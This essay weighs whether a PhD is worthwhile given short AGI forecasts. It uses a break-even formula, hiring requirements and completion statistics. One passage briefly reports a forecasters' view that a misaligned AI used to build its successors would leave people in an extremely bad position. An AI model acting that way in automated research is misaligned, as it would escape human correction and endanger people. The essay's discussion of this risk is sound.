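The shortest forecasts have changed so often that a doctoral student who revised their plans with every update would have done so several times already. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August update made little difference. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive distribution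 had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so a revision towards later dates next year would not be surprising.

### The break-even multiplier

The *break-even multiplier* is how many times more valuable each later year of work must become for a doctorate to repay the delay. Lawsen's 2.2 is one example, for one forecast and with the doctoral years counted as worthless. A more general formula uses *M*, the median number of years until arrival, *d*, the length of the doctorate, and *f*, the value of a year of doctoral work relative to a year in the job the person would otherwise take. If the risk of arrival is the same every year, the chance that AI has not arrived when the doctorate ends is

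S = 2^(−d/M)

For a five-year doctorate and a median of five years, S is one half.

Let the expected value of a career that starts today be 1. Because the risk never changes, someone who finishes a doctorate before AI arrives faces the same prospects as someone starting today. The years after the doctorate therefore account for S of the career's value and the years during it for the other 1 − S. A doctoral student gets f(1 − S) during the degree and mS afterwards, where *m* is the multiplier. The doctorate breaks even when f(1 − S) + mS = 1, which gives

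m = [1 − f(1 − S)] / S

The table gives m for a five-year doctorate.

| Median years to arrival (M) | Chance AI has not arrived by graduation (S) | m if doctoral work is worth nothing (f = 0) | m if it is worth half a working year (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 84% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The break-even multiplier depends only on f and the ratio of d to M. It is the same for a three-year European doctorate when M is five years as for a six-year American one when M is ten. An applicant worried about short AI timelines can therefore gain a good deal by choosing a shorter programme.

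Treating the median as a deadline makes a doctorate look harder to justify than the formula does. Alexander's median is about eight years away. If that were a deadline, someone would have eight useful years by starting work now, or three after a five-year doctorate, so the doctorate would have to make them 2.7 times as useful. The formula gives 1.5 if doctoral work is worth nothing and 1.3 if it is worth half as much as the job. On the second assumption, it gives 1.2 for Ord's median and 1.1 for Erdil's. For a one-year median like the AI Futures Project's, it gives about 16, and nobody claims that a doctorate makes a researcher that much more useful.

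The assumption of a constant yearly risk is least realistic for people with very short medians. Many of them think that current methods will either lead to very capable AI soon or stall. Someone might give each outcome a 50 per cent chance, with a median of one year in the first case and 20 in the second. Their overall median is a little over three years. The table gives a multiplier of about 3 for that median when f is 0, but this person's multiplier is only about 1.25, because nearly all their expected working years come from the case where progress stalls. So two people with the same median can reasonably make opposite choices.

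The formula also assumes that a person's work is equally valuable every year, that they never retire, and that their work is worth nothing after arrival. The next table shows how m for a five-year doctorate with f at 0.5 changes when each assumption fails.

| Assumption | m, median of 5 years | m, median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| As in the formula | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| The person stops working 40 years from now | 1.5 | 1.13 |
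| In a job, the first five years would be half as productive as later ones | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| A year's work is worth 10% more than the same work a year later | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Work keeps half its value after arrival, and the person stops after 40 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Retirement matters little, especially if advanced AI is near. The productivity row makes the doctorate look better because the working years given up are a beginner's years rather than the best of a career. But m has to be measured against what the same person would be doing after five years in a job, where they would also have learned a lot.

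For people who expect their work to lose all its value when AI arrives, the deadline depends on which stage of AI would end that value. Ord forecasts transformative AI to learn how long people have to influence it, for example by solving alignment. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that more than ten years will pass between AI that can do most knowledge work and the point where people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Someone who agrees would use a median in the 2040s, not 2034, and could do a doctorate with little loss. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that replaces their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. On their view, the important work has to happen before AI research is automated, which may be before what most people would call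 AGI.

### How much weight the dates deserve

Lawsen objects to treating a doctorate as a pure delay, because students do useful research during it. He cites Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns published in his second year. This is an argument for a higher f in the formula. If doctoral work is as useful as the job, m is 1 and the date of arrival makes no difference.

Turner and Burns are unusual, and f depends heavily on the topic. Gleave advises students to start with other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety. This probably increases the multiplier they end up with, but their first year or two may contribute nothing to safety. A student who expects very capable AI soon has reason to move to safety work earlier than Gleave suggests and accept somewhat worse training. Lawsen thought that a doctorate done purely to build skills looks worse if timelines are very short.

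Lawsen's claim that personal fit matters more than forecasts is about right for people who think arrival is probably more than a decade away. It is wrong for those who think it will probably come within three or four years, unless they also give a lot of weight to much later dates. When someone's median falls from 20 years to 10, the break-even multiplier rises from about 1.1 to 1.2, and almost any difference in supervisor or motivation outweighs that change. When the median falls from 10 years to 3, the multiplier rises to 2.1, and a doctorate that would have been a good choice for many people becomes a bad one.

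Tristan Cook, replying under Lawsen's post, wrote that shorter forecasts raise the bar for how well a person must suit a doctorate. The multiplier is one way to measure that bar. If the median falls from ten years to five, people whose multiplier is between 1.2 and 1.5 should switch to direct work, and everyone else's choice stays the same. Nobody knows how many people are in that range, because nobody has measured how much a doctorate multiplies later work in AI safety. Cook also suggested working out centrally how many people should do doctorates, but Lawsen doubted that this is a sensible way to allocate people.

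Todd made a stronger criticism under the same post. Lawsen's calculation assumes that a year of work before arrival is equally valuable whenever it happens. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by 40 per cent or more a year and would probably still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent when the danger came, so he argued that a year of community building is 10 to 20 per cent more valuable if done a year earlier. In research, some steps have to wait for others, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. He also thought people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believe, because the community can have more effect if they are. He suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, perhaps 70 per cent of people should plan for the short ones.

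Lawsen replied that work done just before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what AGI will be like, and that research leads may become more useful as a growing field brings in juniors who need direction. Todd accepted that these considerations point the other way. As the table shows, growth of even 10 per cent a year raises the multiplier for a 20-year median to the level of a 5-year median without growth. But Todd's figure was for community building. For a future research lead in a field short of supervisors, the effect might well be smaller or reversed.

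Todd also said that shifting someone's median from 25 years to 20 should hardly affect the decision, but that the probability they assign to arrival within ten years could affect it a lot. The formula gives the same result, and the most useful question for an applicant is probably how likely they think arrival within ten years is.

Ord is closer to Lawsen's side. He argues that when experts persistently disagree, people should hold a broad distribution over timelines, and that founding organisations, writing books and doing foundational research still make sense. He estimates that a book he is considering has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, which leaves it 80 per cent of its expected value. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepted that distributions should be broad but thought most people should still plan for short timelines. The commenter put a 50 per cent chance on full automation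 of AI research within five years and argued that those worlds are riskier. The commenter also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI comes soon. A doctorate is a fair example of that asymmetry, although a student can leave early, which is easier than getting in.

### When AI can do the research

The formula treats arrival as a single event, but AI is already taking over parts of research, so a doctorate could lose much of its value while people still have plenty to do. Suppose AI matches the graduate's research judgement three years after the doctorate ends, after which the graduate and someone who skipped the degree do equally useful work. With a median of five years and f at 0.5, the graduate would have to be about 2.5 times as productive during those three years, instead of 1.5 times. With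 a median of 20 years, the figure rises from 1.1 to 2.0. How long good human judgement stays scarce may therefore matter more than when AI can do everything else.

It is hard to say how close AI is to matching human research taste. In one forecast, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and got an AI better than human researchers by about the end of 2027. When they adjusted their main model to fit METR's estimate, AI's taste equalled the median researcher's in September 2026 in a typical run. That date is a model output, not a measurement. In June, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher and co-inventor of diffusion models, gave a less impressive account. He compared Claude, which he uses every day, to a very capable and willing graduate student whose intuition and judgement are still clearly lacking. A year earlier he had to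 check every detail of its work, but he now gives it high-level questions and hardly ever reads the code.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks that people who believe a technology will transform the world should plan their own lives accordingly. He said this in a talk to young scientists at Stanford, and Huxiu published an abridged Chinese version as *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026). A conversation with a strong graduate student prompted the talk. The student thought AGI might arrive within three years, but a few minutes later was planning to finish the PhD, do a postdoc and apply for faculty jobs.

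The student's plan may be consistent. If the chance of AGI arriving is constant over time and the median arrival is three years away, there is a 31 per cent chance that it has not arrived after five years, and an academic career could be a sensible plan for that case. Having no plan for the other 69 per cent would be inconsistent, and Sohl-Dickstein seems to have met a student who had none.

Sohl-Dickstein also worries that a student might work for two years on a project that, by the end, anyone could do better by prompting the latest model. In an earlier version of the talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025), he concluded that people should work on targeted projects in fairly large collaborations so they can move fast. He admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration, which he found horrifying. It also conflicts with one reason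 Gleave values a doctorate, which is that students can try ambitious ideas that might fail.

Sohl-Dickstein advises people to choose work that becomes more useful as AI improves. His examples from 2025 include building basic datasets, running experiments that are difficult to repeat, and framing the questions that later research will use. He also expects the best researchers to become more valuable for a while, because AI will let them do much more. They would be "extremely in demand before demand drops to almost nothing". A student who starts graduate school in 2027 might graduate after that period has ended, whereas someone already good at research could take full advantage of it. This is probably the strongest reason for people with a good research record to take a job now. It applies less to beginners, who lack the judgement that would be in demand.

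He draws another conclusion that does not depend on exact dates. People often choose a safer career over one they care about more. If AI makes every career risky, the safe choice is no longer much safer, so he tells people to do what they find most interesting, which for some will be a doctorate.

Isola's September essay for his doctoral students seems to answer the same worries, though it does not argue against Sohl-Dickstein and cites him with approval on the value of short-term impact. To students who fear that an AI will do their work better next year, Isola replies that next year's AI might depend on this year's work. He is also not worried about starting a five-year project in a changing field, because a researcher's job is to find the frontier of knowledge and a student can move with it.

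Sohl-Dickstein mainly asks whether a project will still matter when it is finished, while Isola asks whether the student will. Even if AI makes a thesis obsolete, writing it may have taught the student to recognise a bad result. Isola argues that expertise will still matter and still take years to acquire, but this depends on people continuing to have a role in research. If they do, those who have spent years training will fill it best. He believes people will keep that role but gives little evidence, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to prefer teams without people.

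Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, addressed the same anxiety in a July talk at a large machine learning conference in Seoul. In the transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he describes a choice between two bets. People who expect AI to replace them within a few years might sensibly make as much money as they can now. People who expect it to amplify what they can do should build taste, judgement and skills that complement AI. He makes the second bet, and warns that anyone who wrongly makes the first could waste the best time in history to build those skills. However, someone who wrongly makes the second could spend five years acquiring skills that AI has by the time they graduate.

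Narayanan expects amplification because, he argues, technologies change work slowly. Companies first tried replacing factory steam engines with electric generators, which did not work, and then took 40 years to learn to rearrange factories around electric power. He expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, and denies that any achievement in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work.

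This is good evidence that a graduate will probably still find a job, but weaker evidence that they will have time to make AI safe, because what a model can do inside the company that trained it does not depend on whether hospitals and law firms have reorganised around it. Alexander expects both slow adoption and fast progress, with AI probably surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields before it has spread through the economy. Narayanan also makes an exception for a break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, which Kokotajlo thinks is about to happen. So people who agree with Erdil can mostly rely on the history of electricity, but those who find Kokotajlo's forecast credible cannot.

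Some of the skills Sohl-Dickstein recommends do not depend on remaining better than AI at research. He thinks governments desperately need people who understand the technology deeply, and that few of the people who build it want to leave research for a stressful, political job that pays less.

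## What a doctorate is worth to employers and policymakers

A doctorate can help someone get a job, or get listened to, even if the years of study taught them nothing. Some employers require one, as universities do for most professorships. Others treat it as evidence of ability. A manager with 500 applications may reasonably guess that someone who finished a PhD at Stanford can finish other hard projects. The degree can also give its holder credibility with people who cannot judge the work themselves. If a senator's aide has two conflicting memos on AI testing and no time to learn the subject, the aide is more likely to trust the one from a professor.

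People without a doctorate can make up for some of this, but not where an employer requires the degree. Where the degree is only evidence of ability, a good paper or program can serve as evidence instead, provided the employer knows how to assess it. The senator's aide can't assess a paper or a program, and will look at where the author works and who vouches for them.

### Signalling and skill

*Signalling* is the part of a credential's value that comes from showing ability rather than creating it. Higher pay for people with degrees doesn't show whether their courses made them better workers, and the number of research leads with PhDs doesn't show whether the training made them leads.

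Economists try to separate the effect of a credential from the effect of learning by finding people who learned the same amount but ended up with different credentials. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared students in Texas and Florida who narrowly passed the exams required for a diploma with students who narrowly failed. A difference of a mark or two is mostly luck, so the two groups had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in whether they held the diploma. Clark and Martorell found little evidence that the diploma raised earnings.

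Feng and Graetz applied the same method to London School of Economics graduates in *A Question of Degree* (2017) and found that the label did matter. Students just above the line for a first-class degree were 13 percentage points more likely to work in a high-wage industry than students just below it, and their expected wages were about 3 per cent higher. The two results are compatible if employers rely on labels when choosing among graduates they have never met, but not once they have seen someone work.

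This is hard to repeat for doctorates because few students narrowly fail a thesis. The best guess, by analogy, is that a PhD is a stronger signal early in a career and to employers who cannot judge the research themselves. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* quotes Chris Blattman, who teaches at the University of Chicago's policy school, as thinking that a university's prestige matters most for people with little work experience and much less for people with a long CV.

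Admission alone also gives a student part of the signal, since someone who leaves a top programme after two years can still show that the department chose them. This probably helped Ziegler when he left Stanford for OpenAI.

### Technical research jobs

Universities are the strictest employers about doctorates. Professors need a PhD, and *AI safety technical research* describes a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science as pretty much required for academics in safety theory and fairly common in industry. American law schools are an exception that matters for AI governance. They have traditionally hired professors with only a law degree, though many recent hires also have a doctorate.

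In its 2026 job listings, Google DeepMind asked for a PhD or equivalent experience for research scientist roles, but not for a research engineer role. For *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), it asked for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience" and two years of leading a research agenda. For *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), it asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and three years in software or machine learning. Applicants for *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) could have a PhD in anything from philosophy to law, or equivalent experience, but they also needed two years of machine learning or AI research.

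In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a joint job advert online in January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that they did not need formal credentials, although its usual minimum of a bachelor's degree or the equivalent still applied. It asked for significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research.

OpenAI's requirements vary by team. Its *Researcher, Alignment* listing, online in November 2026, includes a PhD "or equivalent experience in research" among the qualities that would suit someone to the job. Its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* listing includes a "Ph.D. or other degree" alongside at least two years in AI safety. For *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, online in September, OpenAI asked for neither a degree nor prior safety work, and was looking for strong executors with good judgement. This job was not the junior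 one, as its salary started at $380,000, against $295,000 for the alignment post.

"Equivalent experience" is the most important phrase in these advertisements and the hardest to interpret. It can't mean much less than several years of research. A strong engineer inside a company can get that experience on the job, but a new graduate may need a doctorate to get it. Job advertisements also give only the minimum requirement, so readers can't tell from them how many people without a PhD a company interviewed or hired for a scientist post.

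Companies have ways of spotting ability other than a doctorate. Google DeepMind's safety team once suggested that engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours should apply. A hiring manager at Anthropic said that anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library in a few weeks, or fix a very serious bug in one, would get an interview straight away. Both tests are at least three years old, and AI coding tools have since made them much easier to pass and so less useful for judging ability.

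Safety nonprofits are about as flexible as the companies. Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, welcomes "unconventional backgrounds" in its *Research Scientist* listing and treats several years of research experience as an alternative to a PhD. The Alignment Research Center, which works on theory, said in 2023 that it was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

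Among governments, the UK has gone furthest in hiring without degree requirements, through its AI Security Institute. For its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post, with a June 2026 deadline, the institute named no degree. It wanted a public record of good work, which could include blog posts as well as papers, and listed training through MATS or a similar programme as useful but not essential. It also named no degree for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a post that needs serious knowledge of biology, though biosecurity employers elsewhere are often stricter. However, the highest security clearance required for that post usually takes about ten years of living in Britain.

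The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is more traditional and has asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, plus professional experience. An applicant in London could therefore face quite different requirements for similar work.

In February 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised for a computer scientist with a bachelor's degree as the basic requirement. For another post that month, testing AI models used in biology, the basic requirement was experience in information technology, and unpaid experience could count. CAISI hired under a special authority that lets agencies skip some of the usual steps when candidates are scarce. Under federal rules, however, meeting the basic requirement only gets an application read, and the people CAISI hires may be much better qualified.

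In 2017 Batty thought a doctorate was essential for research posts. By 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many safety research jobs required one and many did not. Most of the 2026 advertisements accept a substitute or name no degree. The sample is too small, and was collected at too many different times of the year, to support a percentage, but the trend away from requiring a doctorate seems clear. This may be partly because employers now have other evidence of ability, such as a MATS place or a public record of experiments.

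### Think tanks, agencies and Congress

Policy employers care more about degrees. *The Ideas Industry* (2017) by Daniel Drezner, which 80,000 Hours quotes, has the best figures for American think tanks. In a sample of think tanks, 53 per cent of scholars had a PhD at those founded before 1960, compared with 23 per cent at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13 per cent at those founded later. The older ones resemble universities without students, while many of the newer ones exist to promote a particular agenda and have less use for academic training.

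Drezner's figures predate several of the think tanks that now work on AI, including IAPS, where Wehner got a job without finishing his doctorate. High Impact Engineers, a group that advises engineers on careers, thinks many think tanks no longer require a PhD for research posts. At older think tanks, a master's degree and several years in government often count as roughly equivalent to a PhD, even for senior fellows.

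Most US federal agencies rank their jobs on a scale from GS-1 to GS-15. A bachelor's degree qualifies someone to enter at GS-5, a master's or law degree at GS-9 and a PhD at GS-11. Relevant work experience can often substitute for any of these degrees. The table shows the highest degree held by staff at four grades, according to 80,000 Hours' analysis of government data.

| Grade | Bachelor's | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent |
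|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% |

PhDs are much more common in the top federal grades, but six in seven people at GS-15 do not have one. The figures cover every kind of federal work, and degrees matter more in some offices than others. At the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and rules, almost 90 per cent of employees have a graduate degree. 80,000 Hours notes that senior officials' degrees don't necessarily explain their success, since talent and parental support help people both earn degrees and succeed at work.

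The two-grade head start is a weak reason on its own to do a doctorate. Suppose two people leave college together, and one takes a two-year master's while the other starts a five-year PhD. The first can join an agency at GS-9 after two years. Federal rules normally allow one promotion a year, and in many professional jobs the first is from GS-9 to GS-11. With a promotion every year, the master's graduate reaches GS-13 just as the other finishes the PhD and joins at GS-11. Few people rise that fast, and many jobs have a lower ceiling. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against a junior civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes so long.

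Degrees matter least in Congress. They matter somewhat more on committees, which do more of the drafting of laws, than in the offices of individual members. A common route is to join the staff of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee after building experience and contacts. Congressional jobs are still hard to get, and nearly all are partisan, so work for one party can rule out jobs with the other. Congressional staff with a master's degree have earned about $15,000 a year more than those with only a bachelor's, but that comparison does not adjust for age or seniority.

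### Fellowships that place researchers in government

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the best-known programme for moving scientists into the US government. According to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*, fellows must be US citizens with either a doctorate or a master's in engineering plus at least three years of professional experience. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *Time to apply for AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships* notes that a law degree does not count as a doctorate. Fellows spend a year in government from September, and most can stay for a second.

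Applications for the fellowship close on 1 November, and applicants must have completed every requirement of the degree by then. A student who defends a thesis in December 2026 would have to apply in autumn 2027 and start in September 2028, 21 months after finishing. Defending in October instead could cut most of a year from that wait.

For 2026–27, AAAS added a group of fellows working on AI in Congress, as well as placements at nonprofits, think tanks and companies, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

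Doctoral students can try policy work before they finish their degrees. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, ran a 12-week fellowship in Washington from August to November 2026 that was open to current doctoral students, including foreign students already in the country. They particularly encouraged people with little policy experience to apply. A third-year PhD student in machine learning could use such a fellowship to find out in just 12 weeks whether policy work suits them.

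Other fellowships don't require a doctorate. According to 80,000 Hours, recent college graduates can apply to both Horizon, which places people in jobs on emerging technology, and TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress. Some older advice recommends the Presidential Management Fellowship, which was one of the clearest cases in which a graduate degree helped people get jobs in Washington. It placed people with new graduate degrees in federal agencies, but President Trump ordered its closure in February 2025.

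### Who gets heard

Judging by who testifies, legislators don't seem to care mainly about doctorates, so the independent experts whom Chandar and Frazier want to keep could be useful to them without one. In May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who left Stanford without a degree, Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive and lawyer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor. Two months later the same subcommittee called Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all of whom have PhDs. In September 2024 it heard from Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank and had sat on OpenAI's board. Her highest degree is a master's in security studies.

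Altman and Toner testified because of jobs they had held, and Bengio and Russell because they were eminent scientists. A newly qualified PhD has neither kind of standing. A doctorate is a step towards becoming an eminent scientist like Russell, but it does little to help someone get a job like Altman's. Three hearings are only anecdotal evidence, and a count of all AI witnesses by degree and employer would be better.

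Expert reports lean more heavily on academics. About 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and the British government supported. But several of its writers had not finished their doctorates, including Stephen Casper at MIT, Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Deborah Raji at Berkeley. They had already published work that other people in the field used. Some years earlier, 80,000 Hours reported, Miles Brundage was advising the British government on AI while still a doctoral student at Arizona State University. So doing a doctorate can put people in a position to be useful to governments well before they graduate.

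Academic standing sometimes leads to great influence. Bruce Chapman, an economist at the Australian National University, consulted for the Australian education minister in 1987 and helped design student loans that graduates repay according to their income. Britain, Thailand and Ethiopia later copied the idea. Chapman left most of the public argument to others.

It is harder to show that officials give academic sources extra weight. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and valued studies with larger samples more. Mayors who learned about research on reminder letters for taxpayers were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending them. This is good evidence that research can change policy, but the experiments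 did not test whether the officials cared who had done the research. For *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), Avey and Desch surveyed senior American national security officials. The officials followed academic work and wanted its subject knowledge, but doubted the usefulness of the most technical methods, which political science doctorates increasingly teach.

### Comparing the routes into AI governance

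People who want to work on AI policy usually choose among four routes. The table uses American figures, most of them from 80,000 Hours.

| | PhD | Policy master's | Law degree | Government or political job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5–6 years | Usually 2 years | 3 years, full time | None |
| Cost to the student | Usually no tuition, and a stipend | $31,000–66,000 a year in tuition at top schools, before aid | High, often through loans | None, since the job pays |
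| Federal entry grade | GS-11 | GS-9 | GS-9 | GS-5 with a bachelor's |
| Most useful for | Senior science posts, older think tanks, an academic career | Most policy jobs | Government legal work, legal advocacy | Congress and campaigns |
| Main drawback | Time, often on a topic no policymaker needs | Little technical depth | Time and debt | Slower promotion later, especially in agencies |

80,000 Hours recommends the master's to most people. It is shorter, and students at Washington universities can often work in policy while they study, because classes are in the evening and many of the teachers and classmates have policy jobs. For these students, the total cost, including lost earnings, is close to tuition alone. Admission is also much easier than to a good doctorate. The top schools accept roughly 15 to 50 per cent of applicants, though they may also charge high fees, and financial aid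 varies a lot between schools.

It also advises people to work for one to three years first. This lets them find out whether they like policy before paying for a degree in it, and makes them stronger applicants. The average student at these schools is about 26 and has about three years of experience.

Law school makes sense for people who want to practise law or shape policy through the courts, and who can get into a good school. A lawyer can read a bill and tell how a court would apply it, which few computer scientists can do. But three full-time years is a long time to spend learning that skill for someone who doesn't want to be a lawyer.

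80,000 Hours does not generally recommend a science or engineering PhD as a way into policy, because it takes too long and teaches little about how an agency works. Policy makes more sense for people who already have one, since they have already spent the years and can apply for AAAS and other fellowships meant for them. A doctorate in political science or economics on a question that officials are trying to answer is a better option, particularly for people who would also be happy as academics. 80,000 Hours thinks that short AI timelines are a strong argument against a six-year PhD on a topic unrelated to AI, but rarely a decisive one against a two-year master's.

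Oxford, Cambridge and King's College London offer policy master's degrees that take about nine months, and some public universities in continental Europe charge almost nothing. In *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work*, a British civil servant who had paid for a master's later learned that the Civil Service will fund one for employees with a reasonable business case. Some American agencies do the same. People who are fairly sure they want a government career could save a lot of money by getting the job before the degree.

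### Recent work and contacts

In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours describes degrees as particularly useful in Washington, and often required for senior posts, but it thinks a job in AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. Politicians don't have time to study most of the issues they vote on, so they rely on people they have come to trust by working with them. A new PhD may understand the technology far better than a staff member who has spent four years on the Senate Commerce Committee, but may not know whom to contact, while the staff member has usually seen a bill fail and knows why.

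Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute now expects its researchers to direct groups of AI agents and check their work, which nobody learned to do in a doctorate that ended in 2022. A policy adviser whose thesis was about image classifiers has the same title as one who spent last year testing agents, and officials who cannot tell them apart may listen to the one whose knowledge is out of date.

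Officials often don't check whether the subject of a degree fits the job. A reviewer of 80,000 Hours' guide to master's degrees knew of several people at the White House with degrees in international relations who worked entirely on domestic policy. The reviewer thought the degree showed intelligence and a general understanding of government more than expertise in a subject. This suggests that a physicist or biologist who moves into AI policy will get some credit for the doctorate, at least from people outside AI.

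Researchers within AI are less impressed by a doctorate in another field, and they have reason to be careful even about leading experts in their own. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the fundamental work behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. He knew a great deal about image recognition but less about what radiologists do all day. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough of them, so a legislator would have been wrong to take his advice despite his expertise in AI.

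## Completion, jobs, pay and mental health

Employers give full credit only for a finished doctorate, and many students don't finish. The best-known figures are for Americans who started in the 1990s, and 80,000 Hours still reproduces them. Within ten years, 59 per cent of students in biology had finished, compared with 52 per cent in economics, 49 per cent in philosophy and 42 per cent in computer science. The rate in computer science was probably low partly because students had good jobs to leave for. Ziegler, who went from Stanford to OpenAI, would also count as a non-completer.

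Completion rates have probably risen since. In *The Graduation Part II*, Denning and Turner (2024) used official records of 543,611 people who entered graduate programmes at public and nonprofit universities in Texas. The share who finished within six years rose from 58 per cent of those who started in 2003–04 to 68 per cent of those who started in 2012–13. Most of these students were taking master's or professional degrees. Those in academic doctoral programmes were less likely than the rest to finish in six years, so the rate for doctorates alone must be lower.

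British students seem more likely to finish, perhaps because many already have a master's and the course is shorter. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013), England's funding council expected 72.9 per cent of UK and EU students who began full-time doctorates in 2010–11 to earn one within seven years. WISE CDT, an engineering centre at Exeter that trains doctoral students, reports in *Completion Rates* that by December 2024, 58 of its 84 students had a PhD, 19 had withdrawn, one had left with a lesser research degree, and six were still writing up after their funding had ended.

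Completion rates vary noticeably between universities. In Texas, 72 per cent of graduate students at the two flagship public universities finished within six years, compared with 64 per cent at other research-intensive universities and 57 per cent at the remaining general universities. In economics, *Finishing an Econ Ph.D*, an economist's post on the blog Bet On It, reports that 75 per cent of students who started in 2002 at the top six American departments finished within eight years, as did 71 per cent at the next nine. Rates were much lower at other departments, and much of the gap opened in the first two years.

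Some of the gap reflects which students the better departments admit. The study behind the blog post tried to adjust for this and found that a department's rank no longer had a statistically significant effect. But it also adjusted for early dropout, which is one way a weaker department might lower its completion rate, so the result is hard to interpret. Applicants can sometimes look up the completion rate for the place they are considering. For example, the University of California's *Doctoral retention and completion* shows eight- and ten-year rates by discipline and starting year.

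Those who do finish take longer than many expect. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate from an American university. The table gives its medians for 2024, from *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* and, for the humanities, *Median years to non-science and engineering research doctorate*.

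| Median years to the doctorate, counted from | Computer science | Biology | Social sciences, including economics | Humanities, including philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the doctoral programme | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Starting any graduate study | 7.0 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Earning the bachelor's degree | 8.3 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

An American student who plans on five years will therefore probably need closer to six, which adds to the delay that people with short AI timelines worry about. The larger numbers in the lower rows include time spent on separate master's degrees and other work.

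### Who gets an academic post

Permanent academic jobs became much scarcer in the late twentieth century. 80,000 Hours quotes an official estimate that 55 per cent of American biology PhDs held tenure-track posts three to five years after graduating in 1973, compared with 11 per cent in 2010. It also cites a finding of one tenure-track position for every 6.3 new PhDs in biomedical science.

The newest official figures cannot be compared directly with these, because NCSES asks people about their plans as they graduate. According to its *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, more than half of new biologists with definite plans in the United States in 2024 were heading for a postdoc. Among computer scientists who had a job other than a postdoc, 28 per cent were going into academia, down from 53 per cent in 2004. In mathematics the share fell from 73 to 39 per cent. "Academia" includes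 fixed-term teaching and research jobs, so the share with a path to a permanent post is smaller.

For computer scientists, this decline is partly by choice, since companies pay more. But the alternatives to academia also weakened a little in 2024. The share of new doctoral graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell in every broad field of science. It fell by about 5 percentage points in biology, to 63 per cent, and by 1 or 2 points in computer science. Computer scientists also became more likely to take postdocs. All these graduates finished before the federal research cuts of 2025, and some of those without a definite job or postdoc will have found work a few months later.

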